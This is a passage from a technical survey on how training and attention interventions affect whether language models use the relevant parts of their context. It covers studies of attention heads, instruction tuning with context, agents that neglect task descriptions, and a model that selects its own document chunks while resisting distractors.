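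*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) points out that these methods also require access to the network's internals, so someone who can only send text to a commercial model can't use them. One method the paper describes, by Hsieh and colleagues, subtracts a learned baseline to correct for a model's bias towards certain positions. That might help with errors caused by where the passage is, but not with a distractor that resembles the answer.

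### Does changing attention change the answers?

Kukreja and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can direct a model to the right part of its context. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by keeping a few attention heads from attending to irrelevant text. They changed nothing else in the model, so the improvement must have come from the change in attention. However, they knew in advance which text was irrelevant.

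Ordinary training also shifts attention, though its effect on the answers is harder to isolate. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) compared standard instruction tuning with CINGS, which includes relevant context in the training examples. On Natural Questions, the researchers recorded which part of the input each answer token attended to most. Models trained with CINGS attended more to the context, while the others tended to attend to text they had already generated.

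The researchers link this shift to answers that follow the context more closely. However, the training changed both the model's attention and its answers, so the change in attention may not have caused the change in answers. One test would be to restore the old attention weights in the trained model and see whether the improvement disappears. The measurement also treats the context as a whole, so a model that attended more to a distractor would appear to have improved.

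Training can also shift a model's attention away from the relevant part of its context. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tracked seven models as they learned to carry out multi-step tasks. Every training example included the full task description, but during fine-tuning the models generally attended less to it and more to their latest observation. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on Qwen3-4B in all three environments tested. The proposed explanation is that the latest observation is often enough to predict the next step, so a model can learn to do so while making little use of the task description. If question answering works the same way, training on questions with an obvious candidate answer could teach a model to neglect the question.

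*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) uses the idea behind rationale models but has the language model select the text itself. The model switches between three modes as it writes. In global mode, it looks for the chunk of the document it needs next and is instructed not to reason about the answer. In focus mode, it examines one or more chunks and writes down a short fact, such as a name or date. In local mode, it reasons from the facts it has collected and can't see the document's chunks. If it finds a fact is missing, it returns to global mode.

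A distractor in the document therefore can't interrupt the model's reasoning in local mode, as one seems to have done in the NoisyBench question about Dell. It can still mislead the model earlier, when the model chooses a chunk. If the model picks the sentence about the Champ Bowl and writes down "Jeff Dean", it can't see the text that would reveal the mistake while it is in local mode.
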